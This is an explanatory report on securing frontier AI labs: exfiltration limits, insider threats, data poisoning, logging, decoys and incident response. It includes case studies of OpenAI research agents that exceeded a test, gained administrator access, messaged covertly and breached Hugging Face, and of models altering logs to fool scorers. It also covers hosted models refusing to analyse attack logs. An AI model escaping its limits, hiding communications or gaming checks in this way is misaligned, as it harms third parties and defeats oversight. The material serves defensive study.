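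When access expires after each approved session, an outsider who steals an engineer's password on a random day will usually find that the account can't open the weights. As with short-lived tokens, an intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can wait for the next approved session. A malicious engineer can wait until there is a real reason to request access, so expiry protects least against the staff whose work most often requires it.

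### Using weights without copying them

The company's own researchers can also use the model through an internal service that makes it hard to copy, like the interface described earlier for customers' questions. They could submit jobs, such as scoring the model on 500 test questions or training it further on a new dataset, and receive only the results.

The service should limit the size of those results. If each job could return at most 10 MB, a thief would need 100,000 jobs to extract 1 TB, even if the service did not detect that the "results" were pieces of the model. At 50 jobs a day, that would take about five and a half years.

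This approach suits routine tests better than research into how a model works internally. A researcher who studies which parts of a model respond to a word may need to run new code directly on the weights and take away gigabytes of measurements. The company can review that code and run it on isolated machines, but review takes time, and a clever programmer might hide code that copies the weights. A small group of researchers will probably need wider access than the service offers, and the company can reserve its strictest approval rules for them.

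### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of an advanced model are large, so a company can slow theft by limiting how quickly data can leave the machines that store them. The table shows how long a 1 TB file takes to transfer at several speeds.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | About 13 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | About 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days |

At 10 Gbit/s a thief can finish during a coffee break. At 1 Mbit/s the company has three months in which to notice.

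A limit as low as 1 Mbit/s can be practical for a cluster that only serves text, because text is small. If a typical answer takes 2 KB, that connection could carry about five million answers a day if they were spread evenly. Busy hours would need a higher limit, and images or video would need a much higher one. Training clusters are harder to limit because researchers regularly move large files in and out.

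Compression and parallel routes both weaken a limit on transfer speed. Rounding each number in a model from 16 bits to 4 reduces the file to a quarter of its size, and the model usually still works, though less well. A thief can also split the transfer across several routes, such as five machines that each have their own allowance. If compression leaves a fraction *c* of a file of *S* bytes, and the thief sends it over *n* routes at *r* bits a second each, the transfer takes 8*cS*/(*nr*) seconds. With a limit of 10 Mbit/s on each route, a file that takes nine days to send uncompressed over one route takes about 11 hours when *c* = 1/4 and *n* = 5.

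The company can deal with parallel routes by setting one limit for all data that leaves the cluster. It must also prevent anyone from copying the weights to an internal backup server with a faster connection. The network limit does not stop an employee from connecting a portable drive to a server, so the company also needs physical controls.

The third weakness is that a patient insider can stay under the speed limit. Someone who sent only 85 kilobits a second, less than a tenth of the strictest limit in the table, could take the whole terabyte in three years. A limit on total volume, such as 1 GB a month for each project, would catch more of this than a limit on speed. A slow theft is also worth less to the thief, because models go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model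 performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a rival could match a three-year-old model with less than a twentieth of the computing power the original needed.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It called the limits preliminary and expected to lower the permitted rates over time, until an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. The first limits were presumably less strict than that. Setting them also made the company find out where its data was going, which it says made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions.

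Anthropic's 2025 protections covered "basic" insiders but left "sophisticated" ones out of scope. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Two-person authorisation still applied to these employees, but Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop them. It said it would keep improving its defences against them.

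Anthropic wrote that account under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as models become more capable. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the scope and controls may have changed.

### When an insider changes something

An insider can alter a system without taking any data out, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent this. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, who was the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco. He used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny others control over parts of it. A second administrator with independent access would have limited his power, as would a rule preventing any one person from removing other administrators.

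An insider at an AI company could change a system prompt, the code that runs the model, the training data or the weights. System prompts are the easiest to protect, because they are short enough for a second person to read every changed word. The review and signature check described earlier must also apply to senior staff and engineers on night duty, or an insider will use whichever account can skip them. Publishing the prompt would let outsiders spot an odd instruction, but it would also help attackers work around the rules in it.

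In 2025 Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles its weights and security systems. Engineers also had to sign their changes digitally, which made it harder for one employee to act under another's name.

A company can check finished weights against a known fingerprint, but weights change constantly during training, so there is no correct fingerprint to compare them with. Reviewers have to check what goes into training instead. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to compromise a model's integrity, and they list insiders among the four groups most likely to try it. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is relatively easy to detect because the model does worse on tests, but a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase may never show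 up in testing.

An outsider who tries to alter a model by planting text on public websites has to get the text past the company's filters, while an insider may be able to read the filters' code or add examples after the filtering. Read access alone can therefore help someone alter a model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which spies steal training engineers' credentials to learn how the filters work.

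Two-person approval is also weaker for data than for prompts, because nobody can read all the data. If an employee hides 250 malicious examples in a set of one million, and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 22 per cent. Reading 10,000 raises the chance to about 92 per cent, but that could take weeks, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a bad example. The company can help by recording who added each batch of data, so that reviewers can concentrate on batches that bypassed the usual filters.

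### AI agents with staff-level access

Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models with access to sensitive government systems pose the same kind of insider risk as people, because they can leak data or sabotage work. Most US insider-threat rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software. The authors recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and limiting what they can do. They acknowledge that a model that behaves badly in artificial tests may not do so in real use.

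An AI agent with staff-level access needs its own identity and permissions limited to its task, as any other agent does. An agent that helps a researcher, for example, should not inherit the researcher's right to request the model weights.

An agent is also a poor second approver. If one model requests a change and a copy of it approves the request, a misleading document may fool both. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That saves time where a mistake matters little, but a human should approve access to weights or changes to a system prompt.

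### Why research ideas are harder to guard

A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but it can't confine the ideas behind them that way. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, those ideas are in code, documents, messages and the memories of researchers and executives. They can spread when a colleague explains one over lunch or a visitor reads one off a screen.

Limits on outgoing data give almost no protection here. If each of the 2,000 pages that Ding took was a 100 KB file, a 1 Mbit/s connection could transfer them all in about 27 minutes. A researcher who remembers the important parts can take them to a competitor without transferring any files, even after the company cancels the researcher's account.

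The ideas can be very valuable. The halving every eight months is equivalent to roughly tripling a company's computing power each year. The figure covers progress across the whole field, including published methods, so it doesn't measure what any one company's secrets are worth.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even the weakest attackers could exploit human and organisational weaknesses. Many leaks don't require a skilled attacker, since an employee may say too much at a conference or a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think companies can reduce the risk substantially. Protecting the ideas also requires protecting the weights, because a thief who has them can work out some of the methods that produced them.

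Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Suppose a company splits 400 researchers into eight teams of 50, each of which knows only its own methods. A spy who recruits one researcher then learns roughly an eighth of the work. But the division also rules out 88 per cent of the possible one-to-one conversations about the details of the work, because only 9,800 of the 79,800 possible pairs of researchers are in the same team. Some of the lost conversations would have produced new ideas.

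### Research speed, openness and privacy

The burden on staff rises sharply with the level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that, for research ideas, levels 1 and 2 are mostly good ordinary practice and cost little. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme against insider threats and divided networks, which they think a normal company can manage. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may need a government's help.

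A company that expects to need level 4 in three years has a reason to start planning buildings and vetting now, because both take years to arrange. It has less reason to impose travel limits now, because researchers who dislike the limits may leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

Secrecy can also make tampering harder to catch. If only five people may see how a model was trained, fewer people can steal the method, but fewer can notice if one of the five has tampered with the model. Secrecy can hide misconduct by the company's leaders in the same way. One solution is to give a small group of reviewers access across all the teams. Those reviewers then become the most valuable people for a spy to recruit, so they need close supervision. Publishing less has a similar drawback, because it gives outside researchers less information for checking a company's claims about safety.

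Staff lose privacy when a company watches them closely. Comparing Ding's badge records with the location of his laptop might have exposed the intern, but the company would have had to track every employee in the same way. Monitoring also produces mistakes. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 2,000 honest employees each month would lead to 240 needless investigations a year.

A company can avoid much of this by recording every use of the weights and the most sensitive documents instead of reading everyone's messages. A limit on copying applies to everyone equally, so the company also doesn't need to guess who is disloyal. The judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, so a search for government ties might have missed him. Suspecting staff because of their nationality would be unfair to hundreds of honest colleagues.

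## Detecting an intrusion and cutting off access

A limit on outgoing data may give a company nine days, or three months, to notice a theft, but someone still has to notice it. Any of the controls described so far can fail, and the damage then depends on how soon the company detects the intruder and how completely it shuts them out.

### What to record

A log is a record that a system writes as events happen. A useful entry gives the time, the identity that made the request, the action, its target, and whether the system allowed it. The company needs four kinds of log, because an intruder leaves different traces at each stage of an attack. The examples in the table resemble the break-in at Hugging Face.

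| Kind of event | What the log records | A suspicious example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign-ins, new tokens, changes to permissions | A machine's credential arrives from an unfamiliar address |
| Network | Which machines connect to what, and how much data they send | A worker contacts a file-sharing site for the first time |
| Control plane | Requests to create, change or read things in the cluster | A program lists the passwords of the whole cluster |
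| Host | Programs that start and files that they open on one machine | A program that displays datasets opens a command line |

Elastic advises companies to raise alerts on outcomes like these, even when an approved AI agent is responsible. The restart agent, for example, has a good reason to run commands but none to read a cloud key. Refused requests are also worth recording, because a program that suddenly requests things outside its job may be under someone else's control. At Hugging Face, the cluster refused one agent's requests for stored passwords.

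Intrusions can be hard to spot in network logs. The intruders sent instructions and stolen data through well-known public websites, and noze points out that alarms based on a site's reputation would not have gone off. The intruders also scrambled much of the data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the scrambling method.

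An intruder may try to alter the logs. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change records of their own work, mostly to fool the program that scored the test. It says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. A company can protect its logs by immediately copying each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but no deletions. That system needs its own administrators so that an intruder with administrator rights over the servers can't also delete the evidence. The entries should identify each access token without containing it, so that someone who reads the log can't steal credentials from it.

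### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company records 1,000,000 events in a day and 100 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

- The detector flags 99 of the 100 hostile events.
- It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events.
- Staff receive about 1,100 alerts, of which 9 per cent are real.

The detector is very accurate, but harmless events outnumber hostile ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than real ones. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, the day's alerts take about 550 hours. Elastic says AI agents cut its own security team's time per alert from 30 minutes to under 3. At that rate, the day's alerts would still take about 55 hours.

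Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent, while catching every hostile event would barely change it.

The company can also miss most hostile events and still find the intruder, because it only has to detect one of them. A stricter detector that caught 20 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flagged 0.001 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 30 alerts, two-thirds of them real. If its misses were independent, the chance that it missed all 100 hostile events would be less than one in a billion. In practice an intruder's actions resemble one another, so a detector that misses one may miss them all. The company therefore needs detectors of different kinds.

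Combining weak signals also helps. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless events, both will flag the same one only about once in a million events. But a backup program that reads thousands of files at night and sends them to another building could set off both, so operators have to configure the system to recognise backups.

### Decoys

A decoy credential is a password, key or token that no legitimate user or program has any reason to use. A company can create a key, register it with the token service without giving it any permissions, and leave it where an intruder would look, such as in a settings file on a server. When someone tries the key, the token service refuses the request and sends a person an alert that includes the address the request came from. Fake accounts, servers and whole clusters can also serve as decoys.

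Almost every alert from a decoy is real because decoys get no ordinary traffic. The main false alarms come from inside the company, such as when a program that searches for leaked keys tests whether a decoy key works, or when a curious engineer opens a decoy file.

A decoy credential detects an intruder only if the intruder tries it. Suppose an intruder finds 20 credentials, five of which are decoys, and picks one at random. The chance of setting off an alarm is 25 per cent. It rises to 72 per cent if the intruder tries four different ones, and to certainty if the intruder tries them all. An AI agent that tests every credential it finds is therefore easier to catch this way than a patient spy who needs only one.

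Rob Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), makes a similar argument in an article for the training organisation SANS. Each of the agents' early probes looked too minor for anyone to escalate. Lee thinks companies should use decoys widely because agents can't easily tell a fake credential or system from a real one. That may change if developers train agents to recognise decoys. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

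### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI had warnings well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages on the package server and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced the sweep to a security test and worked out that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

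The monitoring tool had worked and the responders had done their jobs, but the decision left agents running with administrator rights they had gained the evening before. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident and what staff must do about it. If OpenAI had listed unauthorised scanning as such an incident, the on-call staff would have had to isolate the agents before debating how serious the scan was.

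Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the server. This time responders found an account, storage areas and command-running extensions that nobody had authorised, and recognised that the server had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. The company resumed its cyber tests on a rebuilt server on 7 July, and agents were reaching the internet again within a day.

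Jake Williams, an IANS faculty member, calls the failure to add monitoring at this point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI couldn't have blocked a flaw it didn't know about, but it knew that agents had attacked this server. Its timeline lists no further alert until 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. Williams's criticism of the monitoring is well founded, whether or not the failure was negligence in law.

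The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned unusual requests from identities linked to the package server. Agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store two hours and 40 minutes later. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI still thought it was dealing with an internal problem. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. While investigating that break-in, it had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. If the two companies had compared these details on 17 July, they might have connected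 the two incidents three days sooner.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives much the same account, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but dates the first contact to 16 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* repeated a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the attacker went unidentified for about a week. OpenAI's own dates now support that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

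METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently examined how the agents behaved. Redwood Research says their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent the decision of 27 June.

Stopping the models took days as well. By 23 July, staff had reported that every program using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another saved version, which it had missed because of the version's low traffic. Before an emergency, a company needs a list of every running copy of a model, including rarely used ones.

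### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face says that a language model helped it detect the attack by sorting alerts from its security tools, and that connections between several of these alerts revealed the break-in. However, according to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, staff did not connect the signals during the attack, because the system had not raised the alerts' severity as it should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

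In both versions, Hugging Face appears to have had the evidence before a person acted on it. The company's list of repairs supports this, since it now aims to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. The intruders were active for about 58 hours, from early on Saturday until Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. That date fits the recovered actions better than the one Tech Trenches gives for containment, 16 July, which is the day Hugging Face announced the attack.

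Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company believed it had caught the attack before the people behind it became involved. He said this before OpenAI identified itself, and it turned out that nobody had been directing the agents. Early detection therefore doesn't explain why the damage was limited.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset service, removed the intruders' access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also brought in outside investigators, reported the attack to the police, and advised its users to replace their tokens.

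iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, which summarises the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, reports that Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered harmless test code across the network, and it looked very like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Whenever responders couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the machine. This probably wasted some work, but missing one real rootkit could have let an intruder back in.

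AI also helped Hugging Face work out what had happened. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded actions and produced a timeline in hours, which the company says would usually take days. According to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it reconstructed the actions from logs that the attacking agents had left on a code sandbox. This was fortunate, because a more careful attacker would have deleted those logs.

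### The order of an emergency response

Some repairs undo themselves if the company makes them in the wrong order. The following order avoids most of the traps.

1. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the affected machines' disks, memory and logs to storage that the intruder can't reach. Rebuilding a machine destroys whatever is on it.
2. **Isolate.** Disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them switched on, because switching them off erases their memory. An intruder who still has access can copy the new keys as soon as they arrive.
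3. **Replace the signing keys.** Create new ones in an HSM or on a clean machine, and make every server reject the old ones.
4. **Revoke tokens.** Include the renewal tokens and any accounts that the intruder created.
5. **Rebuild the machines** from copies that the intruder could not have altered.
6. **Replace the dependent secrets**, meaning every password and key that the old machines could read. A new password placed on a compromised machine would leak again.
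7. **Notify others** of what the intruder reached and what they should do.

The usual order of response has exceptions. If someone is copying the weights, the company should disconnect the machine first and collect evidence afterwards. It should also disable any stolen key to an outside service immediately, because the intruder can use a copy of the key from anywhere. If the intruder has another company's credentials, that company should be warned within the hour, but a full report can wait.

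Replacing the signing key last causes the most trouble. If an intruder has copied the key that a company's token service uses, the company may put off replacing it because that will sign everybody out.

| Time | The company | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Revokes every token it has issued | Forges an administrator token with the stolen key |
| 10:00 | Rebuilds the servers | Signs in to the new servers, which still trust the old key |
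| 11:00 | Changes the database passwords | Reads the new passwords from the secret store |
| 15:00 | Replaces the signing key | Loses the forged token but keeps the passwords |

The revocation at 09:00 fails because the company can revoke only tokens it knows about, and it never issued the forged one. By the end of the day it has to rebuild the servers and change the passwords again. If it had replaced the signing key at 09:00, its staff and programs would have had to sign in again, but the later repairs would have held.

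Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July with the package server's stolen signing key. Nobody had chosen the wrong order in that case, because OpenAI did not yet know about the theft. After a serious compromise, a company should therefore replace any signing key the intruder could have read, even if the logs don't show a theft.

### Can people respond fast enough?

Several attacks and responses in 2026 have published times.

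| What happened | Time |
|---|---|
| From the start of a search for leaked secrets to taking data from a company's key vault (Microsoft's case) | 5 minutes |
| From a compromised account to deep access (Google's case) | 15 minutes |
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the reading of 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| From the same alert to the first attempts to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

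The two fastest attacks are single cases and may be unusual, but a company that prepares only for slower ones will respond too late to attacks like these. A responder who takes ten minutes to wake up, sign in and read an alert would already have lost the data in Microsoft's case and would have five minutes left in Google's.

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this was a test on a known attack, which is easier to detect than a new one, and OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Even if staff meet both targets, up to an hour could pass between detection and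 the pause, which is enough time for a five-minute attack to finish.

A program can cut off access within seconds, but it will also act on false alarms. If the detector from the earlier example paused one program for ten minutes after each of its 1,000 daily false alerts, the company's programs would lose a total of about 167 hours of work a day.

Whether to automate a shut-off depends on how much harm the shut-off itself does and how reliable the alert is. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being real. Shutting off access prevents harm *H* if the alert is real, and causes harm *C* either way, so it is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*. With ordinary alerts, where *p* is 0.09, *H* must be more than about 11 times *C*. With alerts triggered by a decoy, where *p* is 0.9, *H* need only be more than about 1.1 times *C*.

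If pausing the restart agent costs $200 of an engineer's time, an ordinary alert justifies the pause when the likely harm exceeds about $2,200. If taking the whole service offline costs $100,000, the threshold is about $1.1 million. So the company might automatically revoke one token or disconnect one machine, but let a person decide whether to stop the service. Large transfers of model weights are an exception, since nobody can undo the theft.

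Attackers can also trigger an automatic shut-off on purpose. If one use of a decoy key took every server offline, an intruder could disrupt the company with that key alone. Limiting the automatic response to the account or machine that caused the alert reduces this risk. At a waterworks, the response should hand the pumps back to their ordinary controller, because switching them off could cause the harm the attacker wanted.

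OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt suits research, where a false alarm mostly wastes time and computing power. A hospital that depends on an AI service would need a backup before it could adopt the same rule. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face began analysing the attack by sending its logs to leading commercial models hosted by their developers. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and says the filters treated studying an attack the same as launching one.

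Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Delangue told Fortune that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". He argued that attackers ignore such restrictions and that defenders need the same capabilities.

The refusals soon became part of a wider dispute about open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Nvidia founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, citing the incident as proof that defenders need advanced models they can inspect and run themselves. Its members and others, including OpenAI, signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models too early.

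Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. He agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban. But he rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that the opposite could be at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and that developers should settle the question by testing models before release. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

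The incident only partly supports Nvidia's position. Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off the intruders without help from the models that refused. The refusals did hinder its analysis of the logs, and this matters because a company can't be sure it has replaced every stolen credential unless it knows which ones the intruder took. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

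How much a hosted model's refusal helps depends on how far hosted models are ahead of open ones. If an attacker can get the same help from GLM-5.2, a refusal by Claude stops only people who obey the rules. If the hosted model is much better at finding new flaws, the refusal may prevent attacks, but a filter that let through everyone who claimed to be a defender would prevent very few.

Vetted access is a possible compromise. A provider checks a security team's identity in advance and relaxes the filters for its account, so the team doesn't have to prove who it is during an attack. The approved accounts then become valuable to criminals, as Anthropic found when outsiders reportedly reached its restricted Mythos model with a contractor's help. The team would still have to send its logs, and any credentials in them, to another company.

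Lee doubts that special permission is enough, writing for SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A company can test its chosen model fairly cheaply by giving it the logs of an old incident and checking that it answers and gets the facts right. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but noze reports that Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less hardware. A company too small to run even that could arrange vetted access in advance and remove passwords and keys from its logs before sending them.

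## Testing the defences and judging whether they are good enough

A company can find out in an afternoon whether an AI model will analyse its attack logs. Board members, customers, auditors and regulators have a much harder time finding out whether the company is as secure as it claims, because the company holds most of the evidence and chooses what to show them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

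| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | What the company has promised | Whether the company does it |
| Certificate | An outside auditor found the required procedures in part of the company | Whether those procedures would stop a strong attacker, or anything about the other parts |
| Configuration audit | The real settings and permissions on one day | Unknown software flaws, or what changed the day after |
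| Bug bounty | Flaws that outsiders found within the rules | The absence of other flaws |
| Adversarial test | Whether one team reached a goal in the time it had | Whether a stronger or more patient team would |

Policy documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on the security of model weights in 11 published policies. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve developers, judged many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. An assessor can check a promise that two people must approve every access to the weights, but not a promise of "appropriate controls".

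A security certificate covers only the parts of a company within its scope. A company can have its sales systems certified against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, and leave its research cluster out. A customer who sees the certification logo on a website should ask which buildings, systems and teams the auditor examined.

A configuration audit compares a system's actual settings with a list of what they should be. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 accounts have administrator rights by mistake. An auditor who inspects 100 accounts at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten, while a program that checks every account would find all ten. Such an audit could have found the over-privileged connector at Hugging Face, but not the unknown flaws in the dataset service.

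In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws and report them. The bounty's rules limit what the results can show. Anthropic's rules of 7 May 2026 offer no rewards for physical break-ins, attacks that involve an insider, phishing or the hijacking of software packages. These are some of the main attack vectors on RAND's list. Researchers must also go no further than they need to prove a flaw, which protects customers but means the results don't show how far a real intruder could get. The reward for a flaw that a supplier has to fix is $100, at Anthropic's discretion, so a researcher who works for the money has little reason to look for one.

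In an adversarial test, the company hires a team to pursue a goal, such as copying a dummy file from the server that holds the weights. A success proves that a route exists, while a failure only makes it less likely that one does. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a route to the weights exists, and that a good team would find it half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 43 per cent. If a second and third team also fail, it falls to 27 and then 16 per cent. Those figures assume that the teams work independently, so three failed tests by the same firm would lower the chance by less.

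### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Anthropic and a start-up called Cathedral still disagree about a result from Anthropic's bug bounty in October 2026. Cathedral was founded this year by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. TechRadar reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried to break in for a few days and failed, and that its AI agents then found a way in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours.

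An Anthropic representative gave a slightly different account, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, in which Cathedral spent the first days on Anthropic's own software and only then turned to the third-party tools. If both accounts are right, Cathedral changed its attackers and its target at about the same time. The agents may have been much better than the people, or the third-party tools may have been easier to break into.

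Cathedral's draft report says its agents could reach material including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm Cathedral's list. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

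Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. That is better than learning of the intrusion from the report, but it does not establish how much the monitoring missed or how long the agents had already been inside. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) objects that detecting an intruder does not mean stopping one.

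Anthropic then switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security told TechRadar that a repair should be judged by independent verification that the attack paths are closed. By that standard, a supplier's confirmation is not enough, and another team would have to try the same attack path again.

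Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both could be true, since a tester can access very little and still fail to report all of it. The May rules required researchers to avoid reading stored messages and to report any data they saw by accident. Comparing Cathedral's records with Anthropic's logs would settle most of the dispute, but outsiders have seen neither.

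People also disagree about how much the finding matters. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed it for the Washington Post, which broke the story. He called it serious and said Anthropic could have done better with its outside software. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Several researchers quoted in Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* called it a basic failure in third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

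Both companies had money at stake. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells cybersecurity to the US government and to companies, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public hours before the story appeared. The safest facts to rely on are the ones both companies accept: entry through suppliers' software and access to internal business systems.

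### Why the case says little about model weights

Cathedral's entry is poor evidence that the model weights are well protected, because nobody has reported that Cathedral tried to reach them, and the bounty's rules would have discouraged an attempt. Infobae nevertheless counts it among three recent incidents that "bounced off" the vault, its term for the part of an AI developer that builds the model, as distinct from the ordinary office that pays salaries and sends messages.

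Cathedral's access to a sales system does not mean that it could have copied the weights, which may be on a separate network. Anthropic could check whether the two are connected by giving a test team the same access and asking it to reach a dummy file stored beside the weights.

The case is also relevant to other assets. Messages about advanced models may contain research ideas, and a list of salaries and job offers could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe. In a similar case, Hacktron researchers read OpenAI's private code in July. They spent under $3,000 on AI services and received a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae. RAND's scale would put that spending at OC2, well below a criminal syndicate's budget.

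### Which security levels have developers reached?

Few people outside the AI companies have estimated where those companies fall on the five-level security scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised for RAND, and their estimates rest on little published evidence.

| Source | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, May 2025 | Most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few may have begun SL4; some are much lower | Her own impression from dealing with the companies |
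| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay | Broadly SL3 | No stated method; company documents and press reports of incidents |
| The SL5 Task Force's own page | Current best practice falls short of SL5 | The task force's general judgement |

Thiergart (2025) said in a conference talk, *Security*, that developers don't state their security levels publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most detail on individual measures. It notes that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, and limits the rate of outgoing data. But Anthropic enforces that limit in its network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

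Each level includes everything in the levels below, so having some SL4 measures doesn't put a company at SL4. A developer with hardware limits on outgoing data but no working defence against insiders would not even have reached SL3. The 2025 and 2026 estimates don't show that developers improved, because different people made them and neither used a repeatable method.

A board that wants to know its company's security level should ask for a list of every measure required at that level, with a test result for each. One missing measure may matter a little or a lot, and the board can't tell which from a rating of "SL3" alone.

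### Should developers have to reach SL4 or SL5?

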